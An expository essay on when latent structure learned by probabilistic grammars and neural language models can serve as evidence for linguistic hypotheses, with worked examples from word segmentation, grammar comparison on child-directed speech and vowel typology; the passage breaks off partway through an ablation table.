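# Neural models as scientific instruments: when the latent structure a model learns is evidence for a linguistic hypothesis

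## Parameters, latent variables and the claims they might support

A probabilistic model of language is a mathematical rule that assigns a probability to every possible sentence, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Linguists and computer scientists fit these models to a corpus, a collection of text or speech. Some then treat the fitted model as evidence about language, because linguistic theory is largely about things nobody can observe. For example, English speakers who hear *I saw the man with the telescope* may understand that the speaker looked through a telescope or that the man was carrying one. The words are identical, so linguists explain the two readings by grouping the words in two different ways. They draw each grouping as a parse tree, a diagram of how words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. If a model fitted to plain text produces the groupings that a theory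 predicts, that looks like support for the theory.

How much a model's learned structure supports a linguistic hypothesis depends a good deal on the model. In older models, the researcher decides beforehand what each part means. Neural networks predict text far better, but nobody assigns meanings to their internal numbers in advance, and researchers disagree about what can be concluded from them.

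A parameter is a number in the model that we set by fitting it to data, such as the probability of a grammar rule. A latent variable is a quantity that the model's author names and assumes to exist but that never appears in the data, such as the parse tree of a sentence. Linguists also use "parameter" for a switch that is on in some languages and off in others, and some papers use both senses. *A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology* (2019), for example, uses "parameter" alone for the linguists' switches and always writes "model parameters" for the fitted numbers. Here, "parameter" alone means a fitted number.

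### Two trees for one sentence

The usual small example of a model with named parts is the probabilistic context-free grammar. It is a list of rules for expanding a phrase into its parts. For example, the rule VP → V NP allows a verb phrase to consist of a verb and a noun phrase. Each rule has a probability, which is how often a phrase of that type expands that way, so the probabilities of all the expansions of one phrase type sum to 1. The probability of a whole tree is the product of the probabilities of every rule in it. *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the full definition.

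In a toy grammar, a verb phrase expands as V NP PP with probability 0.3 and as V NP with probability 0.7, where PP is a prepositional phrase such as *with the telescope*. A noun phrase expands as NP PP with probability 0.2 and as a determiner plus a noun (*the man*) with probability 0.8. A prepositional phrase is always a preposition followed by a noun phrase. The six words in *saw the man with the telescope* have combined probability *w*, given their word classes.

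| | The telescope goes with *saw* | The telescope goes with *the man* |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that differ | VP → V NP PP (0.3) | VP → V NP (0.7) and NP → NP PP (0.2) |
| Rules in both trees | NP → Det N twice (0.8 × 0.8), PP → P NP (1.0), the words (*w*) | the same |
| Probability of the tree | 0.192 × *w* | 0.0896 × *w* |

Everything in the middle row cancels when one tree's probability is divided by the other's, which leaves 0.3 against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If these are the only two trees for the phrase, the probability that the telescope goes with the verb is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 0.68.

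That last number is a posterior, the probability of something unobserved given the data. We calculate it with Bayes' rule from a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability of the tree before seeing the sentence, which here is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The likelihood is the probability of the observed words given the tree. In this kind of grammar, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it is 1 because the tree already has the words at its tips. It is 0 for a tree with other words at its tips. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all trees that fit the words.

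If the probability of NP → NP PP rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of the other noun-phrase rule must fall to 0.5, but both trees use that rule twice, so it still cancels. The noun reading now scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 against an unchanged 0.3, and the posterior for the verb reading drops from 0.68 to 0.46. Changing an assumption about English noun phrases has therefore reversed which reading of the same sentence is more probable. The two readings tie when the probability of NP → NP PP is 3/7, about 0.43.

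Replacing *telescope* with *beard* should also reverse the preferred reading, since people don't see with beards, yet the posterior stays at 0.68 because the rules that build the phrases don't depend on which nouns they contain. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with *workers dumped sacks into a bin*, where the last phrase belongs with the verb, and *fishermen caught tons of herring*, where it belongs with the noun. A plain grammar of this type must get one of the two wrong, whatever its rule probabilities. The 0.68 therefore depends on the phrase types in the toy grammar and not on anything about telescopes. Blei (2014) warns more generally, in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, a survey of latent variable models, that any data will yield a posterior, so having one is no sign that the model suits the data.

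In practice, researchers estimate the rule probabilities from a corpus. If linguists have already annotated the corpus with trees, researchers can count how often each rule is used. If 300 of 1,000 verb phrases expand as V NP PP, the estimate for that rule is 0.3. Without annotation, the researcher starts with provisional rule probabilities, computes the posterior over trees for every sentence, and counts each rule in proportion to the posterior of the trees that contain it. The telescope sentence would add 0.68 to the count for VP → V NP PP and 0.32 to the count for NP → NP PP. The researcher then uses these fractional counts to calculate new rule probabilities, and repeats the process until the probabilities barely change.

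Likelihood, prior and posterior apply to the parameters as well as to the trees. The likelihood of a set of rule probabilities is the probability that the grammar, with those values, assigns to the observed sentences. For the telescope phrase, the probabilities of the two trees in the table add up to 0.2816 × *w* when NP → NP PP has probability 0.2, and to 0.1625 × *w* when it has probability 0.5. This one phrase therefore favours the lower setting by a factor of about 1.7. If the two settings were equally probable beforehand, the lower one now has a posterior probability of about 0.63. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* applies the same formula to whole grammars and treats the child as choosing the grammar with the highest posterior given the utterances heard. Any claim that learners favour certain grammars from the start then goes into the prior. Researchers can also use likelihood to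 compare rival models, by computing the probability each one assigns to text it was not fitted on.

### What a neural network adds

A neural language model also assigns probabilities to sentences, but it computes them differently. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, describe the recurrent version, which processes a sentence from left to right. At each word, the network combines that word's vector with the vector it computed one step earlier to produce a new vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A final layer turns this vector into a probability for every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that do come next gives the probability of the sentence. The transformers behind today's large language models combine the words differently, but they also compute vectors and predict the next word from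 them.

The parameters of such a network are its weights, the numbers that determine how it combines vectors. The 0.3 in the toy grammar means that three in ten verb phrases have that form. A single weight has no such plain meaning, and a large model has billions of them. The vectors the network computes along the way are its hidden representations, which are also unlabeled.

Kim and colleagues remark that a recurrent language model has no latent variables. Although the network has many hidden vectors, the weights and the words determine each one exactly, so there is no prior over the vectors and no posterior to compute. A researcher working with the toy grammar knows what a parse tree is but is unsure which one the sentence has. With a recurrent network, she can compute the exact value of a hidden vector but doesn't know what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

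*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a latent representation from an arbitrary hidden layer by whether the modeller designed it to capture a particular aspect of the data. A hidden layer may still contain structure. One test sentence in Kim's *Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2020) is *the senators near the assistant are old*. A network that reliably gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *assistant* must retain some trace that the subject was plural, despite the singular noun in between. Researchers can look for that trace and may find a pattern in the vectors that matches it.

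A pattern found by searching a network's hidden representations is initially weaker evidence than a named latent variable that turns out as predicted. A researcher who writes a grammar specifies its latent structure before fitting, and the model can assign probability to a sentence only through trees. Someone searching hidden representations chooses what to look for and has thousands of directions to search, and the network may not use the pattern they find. However, a named variable can also mislead, because a model built from trees will assign trees to any text, even text that has no tree structure.

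The difference also affects how directly a model can express a theory. Generative linguistics, the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky, describes a language by an explicit system of rules that generates its sentences. *On the goals of linguistic theory* (2024) argues that neural language models could in principle embody a generative theory, and that neural models which learn a grammar, with trees as latent variables, definitely can.

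### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use learned structure to support claims of very different reach, and they do not always specify which one they are making.

The most modest claim is about a corpus, or about the one language it samples. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce figures from Switchboard, a collection of recorded American telephone conversations, in which 91% of the subjects in declarative sentences are pronouns, compared with 34% of the objects. A grammar with a single NP symbol cannot express this difference, because it gives a noun phrase the same chance of being a pronoun in every position. Splitting the symbol into subject and object versions gives each position its own parameter for that chance. A claim based on these two parameters describes only how English conversation goes. It can still be wrong if the corpus is unusual or if the model forces unlike situations to share a parameter.

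A claim about how the world's languages vary needs data from many languages, since no amount of English text could establish it. *A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology* starts from a table in which each row is a language and each column is a yes-or-no property of grammar. The model assigns a vector to each language and each property, and fitting it shows which properties tend to occur together. One well-known tendency of this kind is that languages that put the verb before its object mostly have prepositions, while verb-final languages mostly put the equivalent word after the noun.

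Other researchers ask what a learner can learn from a given amount of input. Generative linguists have long argued that children hear too little to learn certain rules unless they are born with a bias towards them. The standard example is English yes/no questions. Children turn *the boy who is singing can dance* into *can the boy who is singing dance?*, moving the auxiliary verb that is highest in the syntax tree. They do not seem to consider the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, which would produce *is the boy who singing can dance?* If a network without that bias learns the right rule from as many words of text as a child hears, then the bias is not strictly necessary.

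Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call this a how-possibly explanation and stress that it doesn't require the network to resemble a brain. They compare it to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even though the rule requires only about a third of a coin's neighbours to match it. This result undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it didn't show how any actual city became segregated. Similarly, one network that learns without the proposed bias refutes the claim that learning is impossible without it, but a network that fails may just be a poor learner.

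In practice, the amount of training text is a problem. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, converted the training data of eight models into years of human experience, at 30,000 words a day. The smallest set came to about ten months and the largest, for a version of Meta's LLaMA, to more than 820,000 years. They also note that researchers can check directly whether a grammar contains a rule, whereas with a large network they usually have to compare the probabilities it gives to a good sentence and a bad one. A sentence can be likely and still be a mistake, as in *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*. On the phenomena they examined, Ziv and colleagues found no support for the idea that a learner without strong linguistic biases would succeed.

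The most ambitious claims concern the minds of speakers. Chater and Manning (2006) review work that treats comprehension as probabilistic inference over symbolic structures such as trees. On that view, the 0.68 is a prediction that a listener favours the verb reading by roughly two to one, and experiments on people could show it to be false. Suzuki and Sugawara use the term "how-actually explanation" for one that identifies the mechanism actually at work, and they judge that current large language models do not provide one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) advises strongly against drawing any conclusion about human processing from its results, whereas *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) values language models as a source of hypotheses about the brain.

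### The linking assumption

Each of these claims depends on a linking assumption, the premise that a given part of the model stands for a given entity in a linguistic theory. This assumption is easy to overlook in the toy grammar because readers take the symbol "NP" to mean "noun phrase", although renaming it "X7" would not change the arithmetic.

In his dissertation, Kim fitted a grammar with unnamed phrase symbols to English newspaper sentences, without showing it any parse trees. The 30 symbols were numbered NT-01 to NT-30, and a neural network computed the rule probabilities. Kim then compared the phrases the grammar found with those that linguists had marked in the same text. Only 64.9% of the phrases labelled NT-04 matched a phrase in the linguists' trees, and 93.9% of those matches were prepositional phrases. About 61% of all NT-04 phrases were therefore prepositional phrases, which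 is decent evidence for a link between the symbol and the category, but much weaker than the 93.9% figure suggests. NT-08 does not correspond to any single category. Of its phrases that matched the linguists' trees, 36% were verb phrases, 24% adjective phrases, 23% noun phrases and 11% prepositional phrases. The symbol numbers also have no fixed meaning across models. In a second, richer grammar that Kim fitted to the same text, the symbol that best matched prepositional phrases was NT-28.

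Philosophers of science disagree about how much this premise matters. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is not its opacity but "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Schelling declared that his coins stood for people, and it was years before anyone collected even limited data on whether real residents move for the reason his rule supposes. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that machine learning models differ from Schelling's board because they start from real data. On her account, they have found real dependencies, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind them. For language, which view applies seems to depend largely on the claim being made. A network fitted to English text has an obvious connection to that text,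 so Jensen's description suits a claim about the corpus. Someone making a claim about a speaker's mind would still have to establish the network's connection to that mind, so Sullivan's worry applies in full.

Drawing a conclusion about language from a fitted model therefore takes several steps, and the argument can fail at any of them. The researcher states the hypothesis as a model, which may contain neural networks, fits it, and compares it with rival models. She checks that the data determine the structure, so that refitting from different random starting values would give the same one. If the model is a language model with no named variables, she must extract the structure from its hidden representations and then test whether the model uses it. She finds out whether the structure came from the data, the training objective or the network's architecture. She can then decide which of the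 four claims it bears on, and test the hypothesis against data that did not suggest it.

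## Testing a linguistic hypothesis with an interpretable probabilistic model

Testing a theory by fitting a model makes most sense when every part of the model has a stated meaning. A linguist who writes her theory as a probabilistic grammar specifies its hidden structure before fitting. The corpus then determines the posterior, so she can't read the structure she hoped for into the data. If the posterior looks wrong and she has computed it correctly, at least one of her assumptions is probably false, and she can replace it and try again. She can also write a rival theory in the same form and score both on the same sentences. In the 1950s, Chomsky argued on informal grounds of simplicity that grammars that build sentences strictly from one end to the other describe English poorly. A linguist can use probabilistic models to quantify such an argument.

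### Box's cycle

Blei calls this process "Box's loop", after the statistician George Box, who developed the ideas behind it in the 1960s and 1970s. The researcher builds a simple model from the kinds of hidden structure she believes the data contain. She infers the hidden quantities by computing their posterior. Then she criticizes the model by looking for important ways it fails to match the data. If the failures matter for her purpose, she revises the model and repeats the process.

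Inference is usually approximate, because the sum in Bayes' rule runs over every possible hidden structure and is too large to compute for most interesting models. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw many samples that together approximate the posterior, while variational inference finds the closest match to the posterior within a family of simpler distributions. Either approximation can be poor, and the researcher may then mistake an effect of the algorithm for evidence for or against her theory. No algorithm can identify a single structure if the data don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

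### Scoring rival models

To compare two models, the researcher needs the probability that each one gives to the whole data set. A model with adjustable parameters gives a different probability at every setting, so she averages over the settings, weighting each by its prior probability. This average is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here D is the data, M is the model and θ stands for its parameters. If the model contains latent variables such as trees, she sums over those as well. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

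Bayes factor = p(D | M₂) / p(D | M₁)

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds of the two models gives their posterior odds.

Suppose a linguist has ten subjects and ten objects from telephone conversations, and 12 of these 20 noun phrases are pronouns. Her simpler model has one pronoun rate for all noun phrases, while her more flexible model has one rate for subjects and another for objects. She doesn't know the rates, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand. Averaged over all values of a rate, the probability of a particular sequence with *k* pronouns among *n* noun phrases is *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. The table shows two ways the 12 pronouns might divide between subjects and objects.

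| | 9 subjects, 3 objects | 7 subjects, 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood, one rate | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Marginal likelihood, two rates | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayes factor for two rates | 18 | 0.72 |
| Same ratio with each model at its best-fitting rates | 60 | 1.5 |

The last row shows that the two-rate model fits better in both cases. It can't fit worse, because setting its two rates equal turns it into the one-rate model. But when the pronouns divide 7 to 5, its marginal likelihood is lower. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible samples must add up to 1, and the two-rate model gives some of its probability to samples where nearly every subject is a pronoun and hardly any object is, and some to samples with the reverse pattern. That leaves less for samples with a more even split, such as 7 to 5. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's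 razor. It penalizes unneeded flexibility without anyone having to set a limit on the number of parameters.

### Checking a model without a rival

A Bayes factor can only compare models that somebody has written down. A posterior predictive check looks for trouble in a single model. The researcher uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one, drawn from the distribution

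p(D_new | D) = ∫ p(D_new | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

She then picks a statistic, calculates it for the real data and for each simulated set, and checks whether the real value is unusual among the simulated ones.

Suppose she fits the one-rate model to the sample with nine subject pronouns and three object pronouns. A sensible statistic is the difference between the two counts, here six. If she simulates many samples of ten subjects and ten objects from the fitted model, subjects lead by six or more in only about 0.5% of them. The model therefore fits poorly, and the size of the difference suggests that the problem is its assumption that subjects and objects share one pronoun rate. The total number of pronouns would have been a poor choice of statistic, because fitting the model already makes the simulated totals close to the real one.

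Passing a check shows only that a model fits the statistics someone chose to test. A failure also needs interpretation, because most models are imperfect in some respect and a flexible enough search for discrepancies will reject most of them. Barkhof and Aziz (2022) make this point in *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders*, a study of latent variable models that contain neural networks. They prefer to compare several models on features of the data that matter to the user, which for a linguist would be the features her hypothesis is about.

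### Finding the words in speech to infants

Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, applied the whole cycle to a problem every infant faces. People don't pause between words in fluent speech, so a child has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. The study used transcripts of adults talking to children aged 13 to 23 months, with 9,790 utterances and 33,399 words. The transcripts spelled each word in phonemes, the distinctive sounds of the language, and kept the breaks between utterances but not between words. The positions of the missing word breaks were the latent variable.

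Charniak, in *The Brain as a Statistical Inference Engine*, explains why a prior is essential here, using a simple model that picks words from a list. If the researcher just maximizes the probability of the corpus, the best list contains every complete utterance as a single "word", so the model memorizes the data without finding any words. This happens because shorter words can also combine into utterances that nobody said, which leaves less probability for the ones in the corpus.

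Goldwater and colleagues avoided this with a prior that favours short words and frequent reuse. In their first model, the probability that the next word is *w* is

p(*w*) = (n_w + α P₀(*w*)) / (n + α)

where n is the number of words so far and n_w is how many of them were *w*. P₀(*w*) is the probability of making up *w* by stringing random phonemes together, which falls steeply as words get longer, and α controls how readily new words appear. The formula makes words that are already common more likely to occur again. It takes no account of the word just before, so this is a unigram model, in which words are independent of their neighbours.

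In the posterior samples, nearly all the boundaries the unigram model placed were correct, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. Many of its "words" were common phrases such as *what's that* and *do you*. The word *that* makes up about 2.4% of the words in the corpus but 46% of the words that follow *what's*. A model that treats words as independent can't represent this dependence, so it gets the same effect by storing *what'sthat* as one word.

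The researchers then revised the assumption. In their bigram model, the probability of each word depends on the word before it.

| | Unigram model | Bigram model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed boundaries that were correct | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Real boundaries found | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| Proposed words that were really several words | 29.3% | 12.0% |
| Overall score for words (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 53.8 | 72.3 |

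Hu and Guo (2025), in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation*, rebuilt both models and also found that the bigram version did better.

Goldwater and colleagues tested other possible causes of the unigram model's bad result. When they shuffled all the words in the corpus, which made the independence assumption true, the model's score rose to 95.6, so the sampling algorithm could find words when the assumption held. To check whether the random-phoneme formula was too crude a description of English words, they gave the model the list of real words and made any other word enormously less probable. Even then, 21% of the words it proposed were merged phrases.

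Goldwater and colleagues still had to explain why two earlier unigram systems had scored about 68 on the same corpus while merging far fewer words. One of them, by Michael Brent, used a quick search that went through the corpus once. They calculated the log probability that Brent's model gives to several segmentations. It was about −217,000 for the segmentation that his search had found and −189,800 for the one full of merged phrases (closer to zero is more probable). Brent's system had done well because its search missed a segmentation that was far more probable under his own model but less accurate. Judging the independence assumption by that system's accuracy would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

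Goldwater and colleagues' own unigram model also assigned the correct segmentation a lower probability than the merged one, by about 21,800 log units. The posterior can therefore overwhelmingly favour a wrong answer. They could tell it was wrong because they knew the true word boundaries. Linguists have no agreed answers to check against for most of the hidden structure they argue about.

The study is convincing evidence about the corpus because the shuffling experiment isolates the one assumption at issue. It is weaker evidence about infants. Some of the merged phrases, including *thank you* and *bye bye*, match errors that researchers have recorded in children's speech, but the model merged a much wider range. Both models also describe an ideal learner, and the algorithm kept the entire corpus in memory and went over it thousands of times. Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2010) studied the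 same problem with learners meant to be more cognitively plausible.

### Comparing grammars on speech to one child

In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) used this approach to test the claim that children must be born expecting sentences to have a hierarchy of phrases. They asked whether an ideal learner without that expectation could infer the hierarchy from what one child heard.

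The child was Adam, and researchers had recorded his family's conversations from when he was two years and three months old until he was five years and two months old. Perfors and colleagues took the sentences that adults said to him and replaced every word with its category, so that *eagles can fly* became "noun, auxiliary, verb". They removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex kinds, which left 21,671 sentences but only 2,336 different category sequences, or sentence types.

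The candidate grammars differed in how they build sentences. The flat grammar was a list of all 2,336 sentence types. The one-state grammar let any category follow any other. Regular grammars have proper rules, but their trees can branch on only one side, so they build a sentence from left to right. Context-free grammars, the kind used in the telescope example, can put a phrase anywhere inside another phrase. They represented the hierarchical hypothesis.

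A grammar's score was its log prior plus its log likelihood. All types of grammar were equally probable beforehand, but within each type the prior favoured grammars with fewer and simpler rules. Perfors and colleagues compared the best grammar they had of each type and did not average over all grammars of that type, so the comparison is not quite a Bayes factor. The trade-off is the same, though, because the prior charges for every extra rule. These are the scores for grammars they designed by hand, on the full set of sentence types:

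| Grammar | Rules | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Regular (best of three) | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Context-free, smaller | 69 | −827 | −27,312 | −28,139 |
| Context-free, larger | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The larger context-free grammar scores 101 log units higher than the best regular grammar, which makes it e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴³, times more probable. It fits the sentences worse by 415 units, but its prior is better by 516. A context-free grammar can use one set of noun-phrase rules for subjects, objects and the nouns after prepositions, while a regular grammar has to repeat many of these rules for different positions.

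The advantage of context-free grammars disappears when there is very little data. Memorizing the sentence types worked best for the eight most frequent ones, and the one-state grammar did best on the 37 and the 67 most frequent. A context-free grammar did best once the set had grown to 268 types.

The winning grammars also handled the type of question that started the argument. Adam's data included *eagles that are alive can fly* but no question of the form *can eagles that are alive fly?* Both context-free grammars accepted that question and rejected *are eagles that alive can fly?*, while the regular grammars rejected both. The learner had therefore chosen a grammar that gets this case right based on other sentences. This weakens the argument that children must either hear direct evidence for each rule or be born knowing it.

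### What the ranking depends on

Even a figure as large as 10⁴³ only compares two grammars. Charniak remarks that Bayes' rule shows only that the evidence supports different models to different degrees, not which model is to be learned. Posterior probabilities add up to 1 over the candidates considered, so one will rank highest even if all of them are bad. Perfors and colleagues say that none of their grammars is a serious model of English. Their larger context-free grammar accepted 84 of 191 ungrammatical sentence types from the same recordings.

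The prior can also determine which model the data favour. In the pronoun example, the sample with seven and five favoured a single rate. The linguist might instead have started from a theory that subjects are pronouns more than half the time and objects less than half, with all rates in those ranges equally probable. The Bayes factor for two rates would then be 1.28 instead of 0.72, so the same 20 noun phrases would favour two rates. Both priors are valid, but they express different hypotheses, and a reader needs to know which one the linguist tested.

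Priors also affect whether a latent variable represents what its name suggests. Charniak describes attempts to discover parts of speech by sorting words into a fixed number of classes, typically 45 for English. Putting *a* and *an* in separate classes and dividing nouns by whether they begin with a vowel is a good way to raise the probability of the text, but these classes capture a fact about English pronunciation rather than parts of speech. Alexander Clark got better results by assuming that each word belongs to one class and that classes differ greatly in size. Charniak treats these assumptions as proposed linguistic universals, so a researcher who builds them into a model can't present them as findings.

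The prior matters a great deal in the grammar study, because the context-free grammar comes out ahead only on simplicity. Perfors and colleagues accept that a very different measure of simplicity would probably give different results, but argue that one reasonable learner is enough to refute the claim that a built-in linguistic bias is necessary. That works as a how-possibly explanation, but it gives no reason to think that children measure simplicity in the same way.

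The choice of what to count as data had an even larger effect. The scores above count each sentence type once, however often Adam heard it. When Perfors and colleagues counted every sentence separately, the best regular grammar beat the best context-free grammar by about 10,000 log units, roughly a hundred times the margin by which the context-free grammar had won when each type was counted once. Counting repeats added much more data but no new sentence types, so fit counted for more relative to simplicity.

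They responded with a fuller model in which speakers either build a sentence from the grammar or repeat one from memory, as people presumably do with *how's it going?* Only the sentences built from the grammar are evidence about it. Under this model, a context-free grammar again scored best, by 299 log units. The assumption about memory is plausible, and the revision follows Box's cycle. However, they could search only some of the ways of dividing the sentences between grammar and memory. The result for hierarchy also now depends on a hypothesis about how people produce sentences, for which the study has no independent evidence.

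Another objection is that Perfors and colleagues wrote the grammars by hand. They designed the context-free ones using linguistic intuition and then derived the regular ones from them, which might have put the regular grammars at a disadvantage. In response, they used a computer to improve both kinds, and the gap grew from 101 to 311. As they point out, only a much better regular grammar would threaten their conclusion, since a better context-free one would strengthen it. They also had an algorithm construct regular grammars from scratch, but the result scored worse on the full data than the improved hand-built ones, so the algorithm evidently did not find the best regular grammar. Their stronger argument is that regular grammars need more rules to achieve the same fit, which would also apply to grammars they never tried.

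Critics can also object that the learner found hierarchy because hierarchy was among its options. Perfors and colleagues agree that no learner can acquire a structure it can't represent. They asked whether a learner that can represent both kinds of grammar must also know in advance which kind language uses. People understand family trees and the layers of an organization, so the ability to represent hierarchies need not be specific to language. This answers the objection if the nativist claim is about a preference for hierarchy in language, but it leaves open where the ability to represent hierarchies came from. Perfors and colleagues also allow that children may be born with the preference, and argue only that this particular argument is a poor reason to believe it.

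Perkins (2020) raises a more general concern, that models which evaluate grammars against the data as a whole treat learning as instantaneous. Perfors and colleagues did divide Adam's data by age, and a context-free grammar scored best even on the first hour of recording. But the learner in that test started with the category of every word and the ability to parse fairly complex sentences. Perfors and colleagues say that a real two-year-old could not draw the same conclusion from an hour of talk.

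The most damaging criticism comes from Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky (2011), who argue that comparing the candidate grammars never tested whether rules depend on structure. A grammar can give sentences a full hierarchy of phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. Perfors and colleagues had assumed that any reasonable way of learning rules over phrases would lead to rules that respect those phrases. Berwick and colleagues call that inference fallacious. They add that regular grammars also nest phrases inside one another, though only on one side, so the learner was choosing between two kinds of hierarchy.

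Perfors and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say that "hierarchical" means only that phrases can appear as units in different places, and that they were not trying to explain movement rules. Their grammars do accept the right questions and reject the wrong ones, but Berwick and his co-authors also want an explanation of meaning. *Is the boy who lost left?* can be used to ask whether the boy who lost is left, but not whether the boy who is lost left. A grammar that only sorts strings of word categories into acceptable and unacceptable can't explain this restriction, so the criticism succeeds on this point. The study supports phrase structure over the linear alternatives it considered, for one child's input and under the stated assumptions, but it does not test different kinds of question rule against each other.

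To test it, Berwick and his co-authors suggest adding question rules to both the regular and the context-free grammars, in one version that respects phrase structure and another that ignores it, and scoring all four combinations. Such rules would make the grammars shorter, which improves the prior, but might allow many sentences that nobody says, which lowers the likelihood. They do not predict which combination would score best.

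## Putting neural networks inside a model with named latent variables

The test that Berwick and his co-authors proposed, scoring versions of a model that differ in one assumption, also works for models with parts that nobody can interpret. The researcher can keep the latent variables named in her theory, such as the set of vowels in a language or the stored form of a suffix, and use neural networks for the functions that connect them. For example, a network can learn from the data how confusable two vowels are, so she doesn't have to guess a formula. But she can't interpret the network's weights as she could the 0.3 in the telescope grammar.

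Evidence for an assumption comes mostly from ablation, which means removing the assumption and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Machine learning researchers usually fit one setting of the network's weights and compare models by cross-entropy on held-out data, because computing the marginal likelihood would require averaging over every possible setting, which is rarely practical. If the predictions get worse, the assumption was probably capturing something about language. This reasoning fails if the two versions also differ in some other way, or if the removed part never corresponded to the idea in the theory. An ablation can also miss a true assumption, because the remaining networks may learn to compensate for its absence.

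### Vowels that keep their distance

Almost all spoken languages have the vowel [i], as in *beat*, while [y], as in French *tu*, is much less common. Phoneticians explain such patterns with two principles. Dispersion is the tendency of a language's vowels to spread out, which helps listeners tell them apart. Focalization is a preference for vowels that are good individually, typically because two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, lie close together. The first two formants, F1 and F2, are enough to identify most vowels.

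Cotterell and Eisner (2018), in *A Deep Generative Model of Vowel Formant Typology*, turned both principles into a probability distribution over vowel systems and fitted it to published measurements of F1 and F2 from 233 languages. At its centre is a determinantal point process, which assigns a probability to every subset of a fixed list of items. Each item *i* has a quality, L_ii, and each pair of items has a similarity, L_ij. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of the table of these numbers for its members. For two items, that is

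L_ii × L_jj − L_ij²

so good items raise the probability and similar items lower it.

Suppose there are only three possible vowels, [i], [u] as in *boot* and [ɪ] as in *bit*, each with quality 2. The similarity of [i] and [ɪ] is 1.8, and [u] has similarity 0 to both. The scores of all eight subsets, including the empty one, add up to 17.28. If [i] and [ɪ] also had similarity 0, the scores would add up to 27.

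| | With dispersion | Without dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Score of [i] and [u] | 2 × 2 − 0² = 4 | 4 |
| Score of [i] and [ɪ] | 2 × 2 − 1.8² = 0.76 | 4 |
| Probability of [i] and [u] | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Probability of [i] and [ɪ] | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Chance of [i] in a language without [ɪ] | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chance of [i] in a language with [ɪ] | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, each vowel is included or excluded independently of the others. An earlier study of the same question, *Probabilistic Typology* (Cotterell and Eisner, 2017), describes the process geometrically. Each vowel is an arrow whose length represents its quality, and similar vowels point in similar directions. The probability of a pair is proportional to the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by the two arrows, which is large for long arrows at right angles and close to zero for nearly parallel ones. For larger sets,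 volume replaces area.

The items in the 2018 model are "universal phones", which are points in an unobserved two-dimensional space. A small neural network computes the focalization score F of each phone from its position. The other numbers come from distances in that space:

L_ij = c × exp(−ρd²/4σ²) for two different phones, and L_ii = c + F

Here *d* is the distance between the two phones, σ measures how much the pronunciation of a phone varies between languages, ρ helps determine how quickly similarity fades with distance, and *c* depends only on ρ and σ.

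The model generates a language by drawing a subset of the phones. Each phone in the subset then produces a point near its position, and a second neural network turns that point into values for F1 and F2. This network, the learned warping of acoustic space, lets a small difference in formants count as a large distance in one region and a small distance in another, much as the ear responds unevenly to frequency. Cotterell and Eisner restricted the network to smooth, reversible mappings, which let them calculate the exact probability of the measured formants, given the phone that produced each vowel.

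Cotterell and Eisner didn't know which phone each vowel corresponded to, so they treated the assignment of vowels to phones as a latent variable. There are about 254 million possible assignments for five vowels and 50 phones. They sampled from these with Markov chain Monte Carlo, adjusted the phones and networks to fit the samples, and repeated the two steps 100 times.

### What removing dispersion shows

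To test dispersion, they set the similarity between different phones to zero. In a separate test, they removed the warping, so that phones produced F1 and F2 directly. The table gives the cross-entropy per held-out language in nats (natural-log units), where lower is better.

| Number of phones | Full model | Without dispersion | Without warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540.02 | 540.05 | 600.34 |
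| 25 | 280.47 | 275.36 | 335.36 |
| 50 | 222.85 | 231.70 | 320.05 |
| 57 | 212.14 | 220.42 | 380.31 |
| 100 | 271.95 | 301.45 | 380.02 |

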